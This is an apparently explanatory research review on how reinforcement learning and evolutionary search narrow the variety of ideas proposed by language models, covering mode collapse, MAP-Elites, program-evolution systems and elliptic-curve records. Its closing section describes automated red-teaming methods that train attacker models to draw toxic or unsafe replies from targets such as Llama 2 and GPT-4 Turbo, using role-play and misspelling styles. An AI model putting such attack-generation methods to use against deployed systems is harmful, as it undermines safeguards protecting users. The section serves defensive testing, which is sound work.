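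Two ideas came to dominate the proposals for the pre-training task: replacing RMSNorm with LayerNorm, another normalisation layer, and averaging the model's weights over recent checkpoints. The model already favoured them in the first round, when they made up 51 of the 128 proposals, and training raised their share to 119 of 128 by the last. Some of this convergence may be justified, since the record idea also averages checkpoints, though it combines this with several other changes.

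Si and colleagues tried three remedies on the maths task and stopped each one early because they saw no clear gain:

- **Adding earlier results to the prompt.** The model saw a random sample of ideas from the previous round with their outcomes. Scores did not improve noticeably.
- **Rewarding length.** A bonus of up to 0.3 for longer output stopped the reasoning from shrinking, but the total reward no longer rose.
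- **Penalising similarity.** Ideas lost reward if they shared many words with ideas from the previous round. Their similarity stayed steady, and scores rose about as much as without the penalty.

The last remedy acts on surface diversity, so the model could avoid the penalty by rewording an old idea. Stopping early also means the tests can't rule out later gains.

Either the executor or the training objective could have caused this result. *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* (2026) uses it to test whether models choose the same next step as a paper's authors. Claude Opus 4.5 chose to change the objective because it took the high completion rate to mean that execution was solved. The authors instead proposed a better executor, so that complex ideas can run. However, the completion rate of over 90% that Si and colleagues highlight comes from Claude models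 implementing their own pre-training ideas. When GPT-5 implemented other models' ideas, the rate was between 42% and 78%. A better executor would remove the zeros caused by bugs, but an ambitious idea can still perform badly when it runs correctly.

### Why the average penalises risky ideas

Suppose a safe idea always scores 0.5, while a risky one scores 0.7 a tenth of the time and otherwise 0. The risky idea averages 0.07. If half the proposals in a group are safe and half are risky, the group average is about 0.285, so safe proposals score about 0.215 above it and risky ones average about 0.215 below it. Training reinforces the risky ideas that succeed, but it penalises about nine failures for every success, and the model gradually stops proposing risky ideas.

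Ten risky attempts nevertheless have a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of scoring 0.7 at least once, which safe attempts never do. A researcher who keeps only the best result can do better by trying both kinds. The expected best score is 0.50 for ten safe attempts, 0.46 for ten risky ones, and 0.62 for one safe attempt and nine risky ones.

### Evolutionary search on the same tasks

The evolutionary search in the same study keeps the best results directly. In the second round, half of the new proposals combine earlier ideas that beat the original code, and the other half must differ from earlier ideas. The share that must differ then falls from round to round.

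With GPT-5 on the pre-training task, the search and plain sampling started with similar scores. The search then scored clearly higher for the same number of ideas, up to 240. Si and colleagues made this comparison for only one model and one task.

Over ten rounds, only Claude Opus 4.5 kept finding better ideas. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 levelled off early. Sonnet found its best maths method in round two and used the same training rule in all later rounds. The rule was simpler, with carefully tuned settings, and a model trained with it solved 69.4% of the problems. The best student in a Stanford course with the same assignment reached 68.8%. On the pre-training task, the best recipe from Opus reached a target error in 19.7 minutes instead of 35.9, but the human record was 2.1 minutes.

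The search did much better than reinforcement learning, but it also used stronger models. Running the search with Qwen3-30B would show how much of the difference comes from the method.

### Whether the objective itself causes the narrowing

In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (2025), GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues ask what a model would propose if training worked perfectly. The usual objective has the same form as in preference training, so each answer's probability would again be proportional to its original probability times exp(R/β), where R is the answer's reward and β sets how strongly training penalises distance from the original model.

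If the original model gives two answers the same probability, a small difference in reward is enough to eliminate one of them. With β = 0.001, a common setting, a reward advantage of 0.1 makes the better answer about 10⁴³ times as likely as the other. If the rewards are equal, the two answers keep their original ratio, whatever the value of β. A correct but unusual answer therefore never becomes more likely relative to a correct and familiar one.

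So successful training can itself make a model lose its variety, depending on the settings. A larger β preserves more variety but also more bad answers.

In one test, GX-Chen and colleagues trained a small model to output either 1 or 2, with the same reward for both. All but one of the runs with the usual objective ended up producing a single number, usually 1, which the model had preferred from the start. The formula predicts that the original ratio survives, so it doesn't fully explain this collapse unless the model hardly ever chose the other number to begin with. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) offers a possible reason. The network may be unable to represent the ideal distribution, which keeps the original proportions among correct answers. When β is small, training then moves towards a distribution the network can represent, such as one that gives the same correct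 answer every time.

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also attributes the collapse to pursuing the highest average reward, and argues that the β term only works against this pressure. It proposes dividing each outcome's reward by its current probability, so that common outcomes receive less reward. Outcomes should then appear in proportion to their original rewards. With the average scores of the safe and risky ideas above, about one proposal in eight would be risky.

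GX-Chen and colleagues instead adjust the reward of every answer above a quality threshold to cancel out the original model's preferences, so that all good answers become equally likely. Many runs of the number test then produced 1 and 2 about equally often. On open-ended chat requests, one version gave 4.6 distinct kinds of answer on average, compared with 4.0 for GRPO, and a separate reward model scored its answers higher, but a measure based on embeddings showed no gain in diversity. In drug discovery, the method increased the number of promising molecules found by about 4% at the lower of two quality thresholds. The method would do little for an idea that usually fails, because most attempts at it would fall below the threshold.

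### Rewarding the best of many attempts

Another approach is to train directly for the best result. *The Best of N Worlds* (2025) does this with max@k, the expected highest reward among k attempts. In the example with safe and risky ideas, max@10 would favour a mixture of the two. However, *Theoretical Foundations of max@k Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds that learning for the best of k attempts is k times more demanding than learning for the average.

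Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, train a model on a single problem in order to solve that problem. Their method, TTT-Discover, maximises

log E[exp(sR)],

where R is an attempt's reward, E is the average over attempts, and s controls how strongly the top scores count. At s = 20, the average of exp(sR) is about 22,000 for the safe idea and 120,000 for the risky one, so training would favour the risky idea. Below s = 11.5 or so, it would favour the safe one. The method adjusts s during training and also starts new attempts from earlier solutions, mostly good ones.

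TTT-Discover trained the open model gpt-oss-120b for 50 steps of 512 attempts each and lowered the best known upper bound for a number theory problem posed by Paul Erdős from 0.380924 to 0.380876. It did not beat the record on one of two related inequalities. Each run cost a few hundred dollars.

Yuksekgonul and colleagues also tested the parts of the method separately, giving every version the same number of attempts. The task was a contest to write the fastest program for a matrix operation on a graphics processor, in which the best human entry took 1,371 microseconds.

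| Training objective | Best time, reusing earlier solutions | Best time, starting from scratch |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 2,061 µs | 5,352 µs |
| Average reward | 1,986 µs | 5,329 µs |
| Top scores count more | 1,203 µs | 5,274 µs |

When every attempt started from scratch, training on the average reward was hardly better than plain sampling, which agrees with what Si and colleagues found. Changing the objective also made little difference in that setting, but it cut the best time by 39% when the model could build on earlier solutions. The table has only one result per combination, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

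TTT-Discover can still narrow. For a fixed s, its objective is highest when every attempt is of the single best kind. The objective can change which kind wins, but unlike max@k it doesn't reward a mixture. (The method also penalises distance from the original model and gives rarely used starting points another chance, which both work against narrowing.)

Riaz, Umer and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty for Test-Time Discovery*, measured the loss of diversity on four maths problems. With TTT-Discover, the entropy over families of solutions fell to 0.65 bits by the fifth round, equivalent to 1.6 equally common families. To counter this, they train five small sets of additional weights on the same base model and give a novelty bonus to attempts on which the five versions disagree about the next token. Such disagreement suggests that the model has more to learn, whereas one version's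 uncertainty may only mean that several continuations are reasonable.

The bonus kept entropy at about 1.42 bits, or 2.7 families, and raised the best score on three of the four problems. In pilot runs, the five versions became nearly identical within two or three rounds and the bonus vanished, so Riaz and colleagues added a term that keeps them different. Their experiments used an 8-billion-parameter model with 64 attempts per round, so it is unclear whether narrowing limits the original method as much at full size.

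### Tests on open-ended ideas

Many of these remedies have been tested only on problems where a program can check the answer. *The Best of N Worlds* uses coding problems with unit tests. *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (2026) tests a different novelty bonus on puzzles and mathematics with known answers. The bonus rewards correct solutions whose reasoning would have been unlikely under a frozen earlier version of the model. *TEMPO* (2026) reports that many methods that train a model during use raise its average accuracy on reasoning benchmarks but lower the chance that at least one of several attempts is correct. It proposes a method that avoids this drop.

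The Erdős problem is harder in one respect, because nobody knows the best possible answer, but a program can still score each attempt exactly. TTT-Discover also needs scores that reflect partial progress. *Test-Time Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues) extends this kind of training to tasks where an attempt is either right or wrong. *Frontis-MA1* (2026) comes closer to research by giving extra weight to top scores in machine-learning engineering, though each task still has a fixed metric.

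In *REI*, Zou, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained models to propose open-ended engineering ideas. The models first learned from successful changes in the history of software projects. Reinforcement learning then rewarded ideas that a verifier model predicted would work. With GRPO, the wording stayed varied while the ideas concentrated in fewer families of methods. The predicted score of the best of eight ideas rose on the training task but barely changed on other tasks. The rise on the training task differs from the result of Si and colleagues, possibly because a coding error doesn't reduce a predicted score to 0.

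A better verifier made the narrowing worse. As its accuracy at ranking pairs of ideas rose from 55% to 67% and then 83%, the share of ideas in the most common family rose from 49% to 59% and then 63%. Noisy scoring is therefore an unlikely cause.

Zou and colleagues propose a remedy, SPOD, which labels each idea with its family and lowers the rewards in families that usually score well. But the best idea from each family in a group keeps its full reward. The table shows results on a benchmark built from record-setting changes to the training code of a small language model.

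| | Before reinforcement learning | GRPO | SPOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Families among eight ideas | 3.7 | 3.0 | 3.8 |
| Share of ideas in the most common family | 42% | 62% | 34% |
| Cases where one of eight ideas matched the recorded family | 78% | 70% | 91% |

This benchmark tests whether an idea belongs to the right family, not whether it works. Zou and colleagues also had a coding agent implement ideas for a recommendation system at Alibaba. The first-ranked idea reduced the system's prediction error in 69% of cases with SPOD and 68% without it. At least one of the top three ideas did so in 83% of cases with SPOD and 79% without it. SPOD seems to help a little when someone can try several ideas. However, these rates count any reduction in error, so they don't show whether the best idea improved.

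## Evolutionary program search with an archive of past solutions

Evolutionary program search usually keeps the proposer fixed, whereas reinforcement learning changes it. The search stores earlier programs in an archive and picks the next ones to edit from there. Unlike Karpathy's keep-or-discard loop, it can return to a program that was never the best. The idea comes from work on evolving robot controllers, where keeping unusual solutions sometimes determined whether a search succeeded. The benefit is less certain when language models are the proposers. Some developers report large gains from the parts of their systems that maintain diversity, but the largest controlled comparison found no consistent gain.

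### Novelty search in a deceptive maze

Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, evolved small neural networks to steer a simulated robot through a maze. The search randomly changes the networks and copies the ones that score best. An obvious score is how close to the goal the robot ends up. In the harder of their two mazes, this score is deceptive because several dead ends lead close to the goal, while the real route passes through places that score much worse.

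Novelty search ignores the goal and rewards a robot for ending up where few others have. The novelty of a robot x is the average distance from its end point to the k nearest end points on record:

ρ(x) = (1/k) Σ dist(x, μᵢ), with i running from 1 to k.

The neighbours μᵢ come from the current population and from an archive. If ρ(x) is above a threshold, x enters the archive, so the search has a lasting record of where it has been.

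Suppose k is 3. One robot stops in a dead end 10 units from the goal, and its nearest recorded end points are 1, 2 and 3 units away, so its novelty is 2. Another robot stops in a corridor 60 units from the goal, and its nearest recorded end points are 9, 12 and 15 units away, so its novelty is 12. A search that rewards closeness to the goal would copy the first robot, while novelty search would copy the second.

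In the hard maze, novelty search found a robot that reached the goal in 39 of 40 runs. Rewarding closeness to the goal succeeded in three runs, and choosing robots at random succeeded in four. In the easier maze, novelty search and rewarding closeness both always succeeded, but novelty search needed about 18,000 evaluations on average, compared with 56,000 for rewarding closeness.

### MAP-Elites and the best solution of each kind

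Unlike novelty search, quality-diversity search tries to improve the solutions it finds, by keeping the best one of each kind. *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (Mouret and Clune, 2015) describes a simple version called MAP-Elites. The user picks a few features, called the behaviour descriptor, such as a robot's height and weight. Dividing each feature into ranges gives a grid. Each cell holds at most one solution, and a new solution competes only with the one already in its cell. The search starts with random solutions, then repeatedly picks a filled cell at random and slightly changes a copy of its solution.

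The invented example below sorts programs by length (short, medium or long) and number of loops (few or many), so the grid has six cells.

| Step | New program | Cell | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, random | Short, few loops | 50 | Fills an empty cell |
| 2 | B, random | Long, many loops | 30 | Fills an empty cell |
| 3 | C, a change to A | Short, few loops | 45 | Discarded, since A scores higher |
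| 4 | D, a change to B | Medium, many loops | 60 | Fills an empty cell |
| 5 | E, a change to D | Short, few loops | 65 | Replaces A |

Three of the six cells are now full, so coverage is 50%. The best program, E, descends from B, which a keep-or-discard loop would have discarded at step 2 because it scored lower than A.

Mouret and Clune tested MAP-Elites on neural networks that recognise patterns on an eight-pixel retina, with a grid based on connection cost and modularity. Over 20 runs, it filled more cells than random sampling, an ordinary evolutionary algorithm and a variant of novelty search. Its best network also performed better than any of theirs, although Mouret and Clune describe their data as preliminary. They suggest that the task is deceptive, like the maze.

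A cell can stay empty either because no solution has those features or because the search failed to find one. The grid alone isn't enough to tell which.

### The same loop with a language model

In program search, a language model replaces the random changes. Most systems repeat these steps:

1. Pick a parent program from the archive, along with a few other programs as inspiration.
2. Show them to the model with their scores and ask for an improved version.
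3. Run the new program and score it.
4. Store it if it meets the archive's rule.

*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), which applies Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve to mathematics, describes this cycle as one in which a generator introduces variation and an evaluator measures fitness. The systems differ mainly in how they keep the archive varied.

| System | How it keeps programs varied |
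|---|---|
| FunSearch (2023) | Separate populations, called islands |
| AlphaEvolve (2025) | Islands or a MAP-Elites grid |
| OpenEvolve (2025) | Islands, a MAP-Elites grid and inspiration programs |
| ShinkaEvolve (2025) | Islands, a preference for parents with few offspring, and rejection of near-copies |

Islands evolve side by side, so a program that does well on one can't immediately take over the others. Beck, Ogren and Kobren note in *Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling* (2026) that FunSearch, also from Google DeepMind, already combined islands with a preference for high-scoring parents and prompts that contain several earlier programs. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) gives program length and code complexity as examples of features for AlphaEvolve's grid.

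*ShinkaEvolve* (Lange, Imajuku and Cetin, 2025) starts every island from the same program and occasionally moves programs between islands, but never an island's best one. It weights each possible parent by s/(1 + N), where s is between 0 and 1 and rises with the parent's score, and N is the number of offspring the parent already has. A strong program with s = 0.9 and nine offspring gets a weight of 0.09. A program with the median score has s = 0.5, so if it has no offspring, the loop picks it more than five times as often as the strong one.

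ShinkaEvolve also compares the code of each new program with the others on its island. If the highest cosine similarity is above 0.95, a second language model judges whether the program is meaningfully different, and the loop drops near-copies before running them.

### Edits that return to old programs

Classical evolutionary algorithms rely on random mutation to keep producing new forms. In *Mutation Without Variation*, Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026) tested whether mutation by a language model does the same. They asked a model to change a small program, then to change the result, and so on for 300 steps, accepting every valid change. They didn't score the programs, so selection couldn't narrow the range of forms.

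In 87% of these chains, more than 93% of the changes led back to an earlier program structure. Most of the remaining variation came from swapping details, such as "left" for "right", within the same structure. A classical operator that replaces a random part of the program did not converge to a comparable degree. The programs used a toy language with only 17 building blocks, and the model was given only the current program, so it had no record of earlier ones to avoid.

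Full systems repeat themselves too. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (2026) examined 121 runs and found that about 30% of the lines models added were identical to lines deleted earlier in the same run. In 118 of the runs, this share grew over time. An archive that stores only surviving programs doesn't prevent this, because it has no record of what the search removed. The paper suggests showing the model a program's deletion history.

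### Removing the diversity part

Diversity helped in the developers' own tests. Lange and colleagues compared versions of ShinkaEvolve on a circle-packing problem, where the goal is to fit 26 circles in a square with the largest possible sum of radii. Rejecting near-copies worked much better than accepting every proposal, and adding the second model's judgement made little further difference. Results improved quickly but soon levelled off when the system always edited the best program, while they kept improving with the weighted choice of parents.

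*CodeEvolve* (2025) reports a similar result for another system. On the same problem, a naive version needed more than twice as many evaluations to match the full one. With 32 circles, only the full version beat AlphaEvolve (a sum of 2.93956 against 2.93794). The paper names the MAP-Elites grid and the pattern of migration between islands as key to beating AlphaEvolve.

The most thorough comparison, *Automated Discovery Has No Universally Superior Harness* (Gupta, Lei and colleagues, 2026), doesn't support these claims. The researchers started with a loop that always edits the best program and added the parts of OpenEvolve step by step. They tested 30 designs on three mathematical problems with four models, using more than 3.1 million proposals. For a given model and problem, every design had the same number of proposals.

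Picking parents from several top programs instead of only the best one gave no significant gain. Occasionally picking a parent from the whole history helped in some cases and hurt in others. Full OpenEvolve-style designs, with a grid, inspiration programs and islands, generally ranked below simpler ones. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the right design depends on the model and the problem.

Their runs were short, with 160 to 1,600 proposals each. Splitting 160 proposals among five islands gives each only 32, which may be too few for separate populations to be useful. The steps from the simple loop to OpenEvolve also didn't include rejecting near-copies, the part that helped ShinkaEvolve. He and colleagues found that rejecting repeats kept edits to training code more varied than favouring rare kinds of edits did. Avoiding repeats may therefore be more useful than maintaining a grid or islands,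 but nobody has compared all three in one system.

Beck and colleagues went further and dropped the archive. Their method, Hill Sampling, asks a model for up to 512 separate edits of the best program so far, keeps the best result and repeats. On circle packing, it set a record of 2.63598308 among published methods after 14 rounds, or 7,168 proposals. It also beat AlphaEvolve on the Erdős problem that TTT-Discover worked on, but not on a third problem about sets of integers. Beck and colleagues tested a range of mechanisms for diversity and found none necessary.

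However, final scores on circle packing no longer distinguish good methods. The new record exceeds the previous one by less than a hundred-millionth, and ShinkaEvolve and CodeEvolve both reached 2.63598. The methods still differ in how many evaluations they need. ShinkaEvolve needed about 150, so its diversity mechanisms might save many attempts even if they don't change the final result. But it also used stronger models and a prompt with many expert hints. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) found that ShinkaEvolve reached its known result in all three runs with those hints and in only one of three without them.

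Gideoni and colleagues gave ShinkaEvolve and two simple methods the same minimal prompts and a budget of $20 per problem. Independent sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four of nine mathematical problems. The other method, which showed the model randomly chosen earlier programs that had run successfully, regardless of their scores, matched or beat it on six. ShinkaEvolve had only one run per problem, so more runs could reverse some of these results.

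### Counting tokens instead of proposals

Comparisons with independent sampling usually give both methods the same number of proposals. This favours evolutionary search, which uses more tokens per proposal because its prompts contain earlier programs and grow during the run. *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026) found that each evolutionary proposal used 16,000 to 39,000 tokens, about six times as many as an independent sample. The paper reanalysed 600 runs of three systems with GPT-5-mini and compared the two methods at equal token counts. The table shows the evolutionary score divided by the independent-sampling score.

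| Task | OpenEvolve | EvoX | AdaEvolve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heilbronn triangles | 1.27 | 1.28 | 1.23 |
| Data transfer (Cloudcast) | 0.99 | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| Circle packing | 1.01 | 1.04 | 1.04 |
| Transaction scheduling | 1.02 | 1.04 | 1.02 |
| Serving language models (PRISM) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Evolutionary search had a big advantage only on the Heilbronn problem, which asks for points to be placed in a shape so that the smallest triangle formed by any three is as large as possible. Oved and colleagues attribute this to a long path of improvements, along which editing a good program keeps producing better ones. On the other tasks, a fresh attempt was almost as good. But the evolutionary runs were still improving when the comparison ended, so longer runs might show a larger advantage.

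These figures measure the benefit of building on earlier programs, which includes the effect of selection as well as diversity. They can also be wrong if no one checks the programs. Before Oved and colleagues checked them, AdaEvolve appeared to be five times as good as sampling at transaction scheduling, but its best program had scheduled only 3 of the 300 transactions. An archive can make such errors worse because the search can build new programs from the faulty one. In the worst run, the 69 top-scoring programs all left out transactions in this way.

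### Responding to stagnation

Several systems increase exploration only when progress slows or stops. *AdaEvolve* (2026) tracks recent improvements on each island and explores more as they shrink. *TurboEvolve* (2026) asks for more candidates per round on an island that has stalled. In *Component-Aware Feedback for Self-Evolving Programs* (2026), a stalled search triggers a separate request for new directions, which later edits carry out. *Adaptive Graph-of-Islands Evolution for Automatic Feature Engineering with LLMs* (2026) transfers ideas between islands once one is saturated.

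The table gives a rough test of this approach, because OpenEvolve's exploration settings don't adapt in this way. At equal token cost, AdaEvolve did better on two tasks, worse on one and about the same on two. The systems differ in other ways, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of responding to stagnation.

More runs could also change how the strategies rank. *Evolution or Illusion?* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026), a companion study of three strategies on five tasks, found that the strategy that looked worst on one task with a single run was the best with 40 runs.

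A search may also stop improving because of justified convergence, as may be happening in circle packing. More exploration would then be wasted.

### Surprise as a reward

Novelty can also be measured by how much a result changes a model's beliefs, which avoids having to choose features. Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues (2025), in *AutoDiscovery*, use this measure, called Bayesian surprise, to guide a system that proposes hypotheses about a dataset and tests them. Bayesian surprise is usually calculated as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the beliefs after and before the evidence. If a model gives a hypothesis the probability p beforehand and q afterwards, then

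surprise = q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

Suppose a model is 90% confident in a hypothesis. If the data raise its confidence to 95%, the surprise is 0.02 nats. If they lower it to 10%, the surprise is 1.76 nats, about a hundred times as much. The system therefore gets little reward for confirming hypotheses that the model already rates as likely.

On 21 datasets from fields such as biology and economics, AutoDiscovery produced 5% to 29% more findings that were surprising to the language model than competing methods did with the same budget. This is partly expected, since the system rewards findings that surprise the model. The human evaluation is better evidence, because about two-thirds of the findings also surprised experts in the field.

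Surprise has its own weaknesses as a reward. A programming error that reverses a well-known result would score very highly. And if the model's initial belief doesn't take earlier findings into account, ten versions of the same surprising finding could all earn a high reward.

### Novelty along the wrong features

A more basic objection to novelty search and MAP-Elites is that they reward differences only in the features the user has chosen, so a search can fill its whole grid and still miss the differences that matter. If the features are program length and code complexity, one algorithm written six ways could fill all six cells in the example above, giving 100% coverage with only one idea. ShinkaEvolve's comparison of code may likewise capture only surface diversity.

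The maze experiments show how much this can matter. Lehman and Stanley removed two outer walls from the hard maze, so robots could wander into empty space and always end up somewhere new. Novelty search succeeded in only five of 100 runs, compared with two for the search that rewarded closeness to the goal. In another test, with the walls back in place, they described each robot only by its distance from the goal. Robots in very different places then counted as the same if they were equally far away, and novelty search succeeded in 11 of 40 runs.

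One reply is that the features don't have to be precise. When Lehman and Stanley divided the maze into 16 squares and treated all robots in a square as the same, the search took about three times as long but still found the goal. Recording a robot's position 200 times during its run, which gives 400 numbers instead of two, made no significant difference. But the features do have to separate the intermediate solutions that lead to the goal. In a maze it's easy to guess that location will do this, but for an open research problem nobody may know which features will.

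A language model can also sort programs by the idea behind them, much as He and colleagues sorted edits to training code into nine kinds. This brings the features closer to what people care about, but it can't reveal a kind of idea that the categories leave out. Islands don't require choosing features, but they don't guarantee variety, especially if they all start from the same program and use the same model.

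### Scores without diagnoses

Wen and colleagues, who preferred agents that read their own training logs, acknowledge that evolutionary search can stay varied by returning to neglected directions. They object that a score alone doesn't show why an idea failed. If a new training method fails because the updates to the model's weights became far too large, an evolutionary search might give up on the whole direction, while an agent that reads the logs could lower the learning rate and try again. They also expect such agents, unlike a fixed selection rule, to improve as language models get better at planning and analysis.

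Their evidence again comes only from development runs. The objection also applies less to recent systems than to the original MAP-Elites. ShinkaEvolve stores written feedback and several measurements with each program, shows them to the model, and periodically summarises what has worked. A system can therefore combine an archive with diagnosis. Beck and colleagues found that the model didn't need to see the results of running its code on their three problems, but there is probably less to diagnose in a program that packs circles than in a failed training run.

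Agents can also lose diversity even when they can diagnose their own results. The nine agents without assigned directions could read their own logs, but they still clustered in a few families of methods.

### Records within a known technique

The formulation of a problem can matter more than the search method. One of the nine problems that Gideoni and colleagues tested is to find the lowest possible upper bound in an inequality from analysis. AlphaEvolve had lowered the bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521, and all the methods they tested reached the same value. When they reformulated the problem to include a larger class of functions, every method reached 0.3482, an improvement about 20 times as large as AlphaEvolve's.

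The records for elliptic curves show how far a search can get when its main technique stays the same. An elliptic curve is an equation of the form y² = x³ + ax + b, and its rank is the number of independent starting points needed to generate all its infinite families of solutions in fractions. Curves of high rank are extremely rare. The highest known rank rose from at least 28 in 2006 to at least 29 in 2024, according to *Transformation*, Quanta Magazine's column on mathematics and AI.

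In August 2026, two Anthropic employees, Levent Alpöge and Ava Howell, announced curves of rank at least 30 and then 31. Bischoff reports in *AI steals mathematicians’ record for most complicated curve* that Claude beat the old record in days. By November, researchers using AI had found thousands of curves of rank at least 30 and three of rank at least 32. The page *Rank ≥ 32* gives one of these three, with 32 independent points on it, so others can check the result.

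All the new curves came from a technique that the mathematician Noam Elkies developed in 2006, which looks for curves in slices of a suitable surface. For years, only Elkies's own surface had proved useful. From August onwards, Samuel Li, an engineer and amateur number theorist, found several more useful surfaces, so the search expanded but still used the same technique.

Li estimates that he and others have searched about 10¹⁹ curves. Nobody knows whether ranks have an upper limit. Blair Butler, who helped find one of the three record curves, told Quanta Magazine that answering this question seems to require "some kind of genuine new idea".

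## Automated search for different kinds of model failure

Developers also use search loops to find a language model's failures before its users do. In automated red-teaming, a proposer writes test inputs for another model, the target. Each input is a guess that the target will fail on it, for instance by insulting the user. The target's reply tests the guess, and an evaluator decides whether the reply counts as a failure.

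Developers who test a model want a list of different failures, whereas a search for a better program needs only one good result. But an automated search can most easily reach a high success rate by repeating a test that has already worked. *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) points out that such repetition also weakens any training based on the results, because a model trained only on similar attacks learns from a narrower range of failures.

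### Questions about being invisible

An early experiment had this problem. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) used DeepMind's Gopher model to write questions for a chatbot based on the same model. A smaller version of Gopher judged whether the chatbot's replies were offensive.

A language model simply prompted to write questions for a chatbot produced half a million different ones, and 18,444 of them (3.7%) led to offensive replies. Training the model with reinforcement learning raised the rate to over 40%. But 78% of its questions then contained the word "invisible", such as asking what the chatbot would do if it were invisible, so most of them tested the same weakness.

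Training rewarded offensive replies with weight 1 − α and penalized moving away from the original model with weight α. The questions about invisibility came from training with α = 0.3. At α = 0.4, the questions were about as varied as those written by paid human testers, and about as likely to provoke an offensive reply. A stronger penalty therefore made the questions more varied but less successful, and it doesn't reward the proposer for finding anything new.

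The automated search still found things that people had missed. Of the 100 noun phrases most strongly linked to offensive replies, 37 did not appear in the human testers' dataset.

### Why success makes attacks alike

Tava (2026), in *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, looked for the point in the loop where the attacker's diversity begins to fall. The target also learned from the attacks in one condition and stayed fixed in the other. After 12 of 24 iterations, the attacker's diversity retention was 0.891 against the learning target and 0.496 against the fixed one. Letting the target learn delayed the loss of diversity but did not prevent it.

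Attacks that resembled earlier successes worked 10 to 15 percentage points more often than attacks that resembled earlier failures. The size of the training updates made little difference. Tava therefore attributes the narrowing to a reward that counts only success. Under that reward, the attacker correctly learns to stay close to its past successes.

### Rewards for novelty

One remedy is to pay the proposer for tests it has not tried before. Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models*, train it to maximise the average of

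R(y) − β KL − λ_E log π(x | z) + Σ λᵢ Bᵢ(x).

Here R(y) is the toxicity of the target's reply y to test x, and KL is the distance from the original model. The third term is an entropy bonus that rewards tests with a low π(x | z), the proposer's probability of writing x given the instruction z. One Bᵢ term rewards tests that differ in wording from all earlier ones, and the other rewards tests that differ in meaning.

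A proposer that picks at random among five known tests can keep the same entropy bonus forever, but its novelty rewards fall with each repeat.

The proposer was GPT-2, with only 137 million parameters. When the target model had to continue film reviews, the method provoked toxic text about as often as ordinary reinforcement learning did, but with more varied tests. Against two models that follow instructions, it provoked toxic text more often and its tests were also more varied. No value of β gave the same combination of success and variety, and neither did raising the temperature to 2. The entropy bonus alone barely increased diversity.

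Hong and colleagues also tested LLaMA2-7b-chat, a model trained to avoid toxic replies, and report 196 prompts that made it produce them. The examples in their main table cast doubt on that number. When asked what a child can do for a parent, the model politely answered that a child can't do anything, and the classifier gave this reply an 85% probability of being toxic. The other three replies in the table are also odd and polite. The search was supposed to find toxic replies, and these are errors of a different kind.

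Later work found other problems with rewarding diversity. *DiveR-CT* (2024) reports that rewarding tests for differing in meaning from earlier ones helps at first but works less well as training continues. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) added a diversity term that slightly lowered success on familiar kinds of attack and raised it on unfamiliar ones. However, adding the term made training collapse under the settings that had worked best without it.

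### A grid of risks and styles

*Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024) uses MAP-Elites, the search that keeps the best solution in each cell of a grid, to find prompts that draw unsafe replies from a target model. The grid has ten categories of risk, such as fraud or self-harm, and ten styles of attack, such as role play or misspelling. In each round, the loop picks a stored prompt and a different cell, favouring cells whose current prompts are weak. A language model rewrites the prompt to fit the new cell. A judge then compares the target's replies to the new prompt and to the one already in that cell, and the loop keeps whichever prompt drew the less safe reply.

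After 2,000 rounds, about 92% of the 100 stored prompts worked against Llama 2-chat 7B. The search did worse when it wrote each prompt from scratch or when it rewrote prompts only within their own cell. An attack that works for one risk can therefore be a useful starting point for another.

The loop also discards any new prompt worded too similarly to its parent. Without this filter, the success rate rose from 92% to 99%, but overlap in wording across the grid, measured by self-BLEU, rose from 0.42 to 0.79. The search was reusing its most effective prompts in several cells, so a full grid can contain many copies of one attack.

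Samvelyan and colleagues then trained the target to refuse 1,200 of the prompts. On 300 prompts from separate runs of the same search, the success rate fell from 92% to 0.3%. But when they ran the search again on the retrained model, the success rate still reached 39%. The 300 prompts resembled the training data, so testing on them greatly underestimated how often a new search would succeed.

### Varied goals before training

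Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, separate the choice of goal from the search for a way to reach it. A language model first writes a long list of goals, each with a yes-or-no question for the evaluator. If the goal is to make the target recommend daily exercise, the question is whether the reply does so. Reinforcement learning then trains one attacker on all the goals, with the reward

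R = success × similarity to an example × difference from earlier attempts × brevity.

The example is a simple, usually unsuccessful attack written for the goal, and it keeps attacks for different goals distinct. The attacker makes several attempts per goal, and the third factor applies from the second attempt onwards. In the full version, this factor removes the part of each embedding that the goals account for, so it compares only style. The last factor is meant to stop the attacker from raising its diversity score by padding attacks with arbitrary text.

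The table shows results for OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo on requests for unsafe content. Higher numbers mean more variety. The figures for trained attackers are averages over three training runs.

| Method | Success rate | Overall variety | Variety of style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting with one example, no training | 1% | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| Reinforcement learning for success only | 96% | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Novelty rewards, as in Hong and colleagues | 69% | 0.08 | 0.21 |
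| Assigned goals | 89% | 0.11 | 0.31 |
| Assigned goals, several attempts | 86% | 0.15 | 0.38 |
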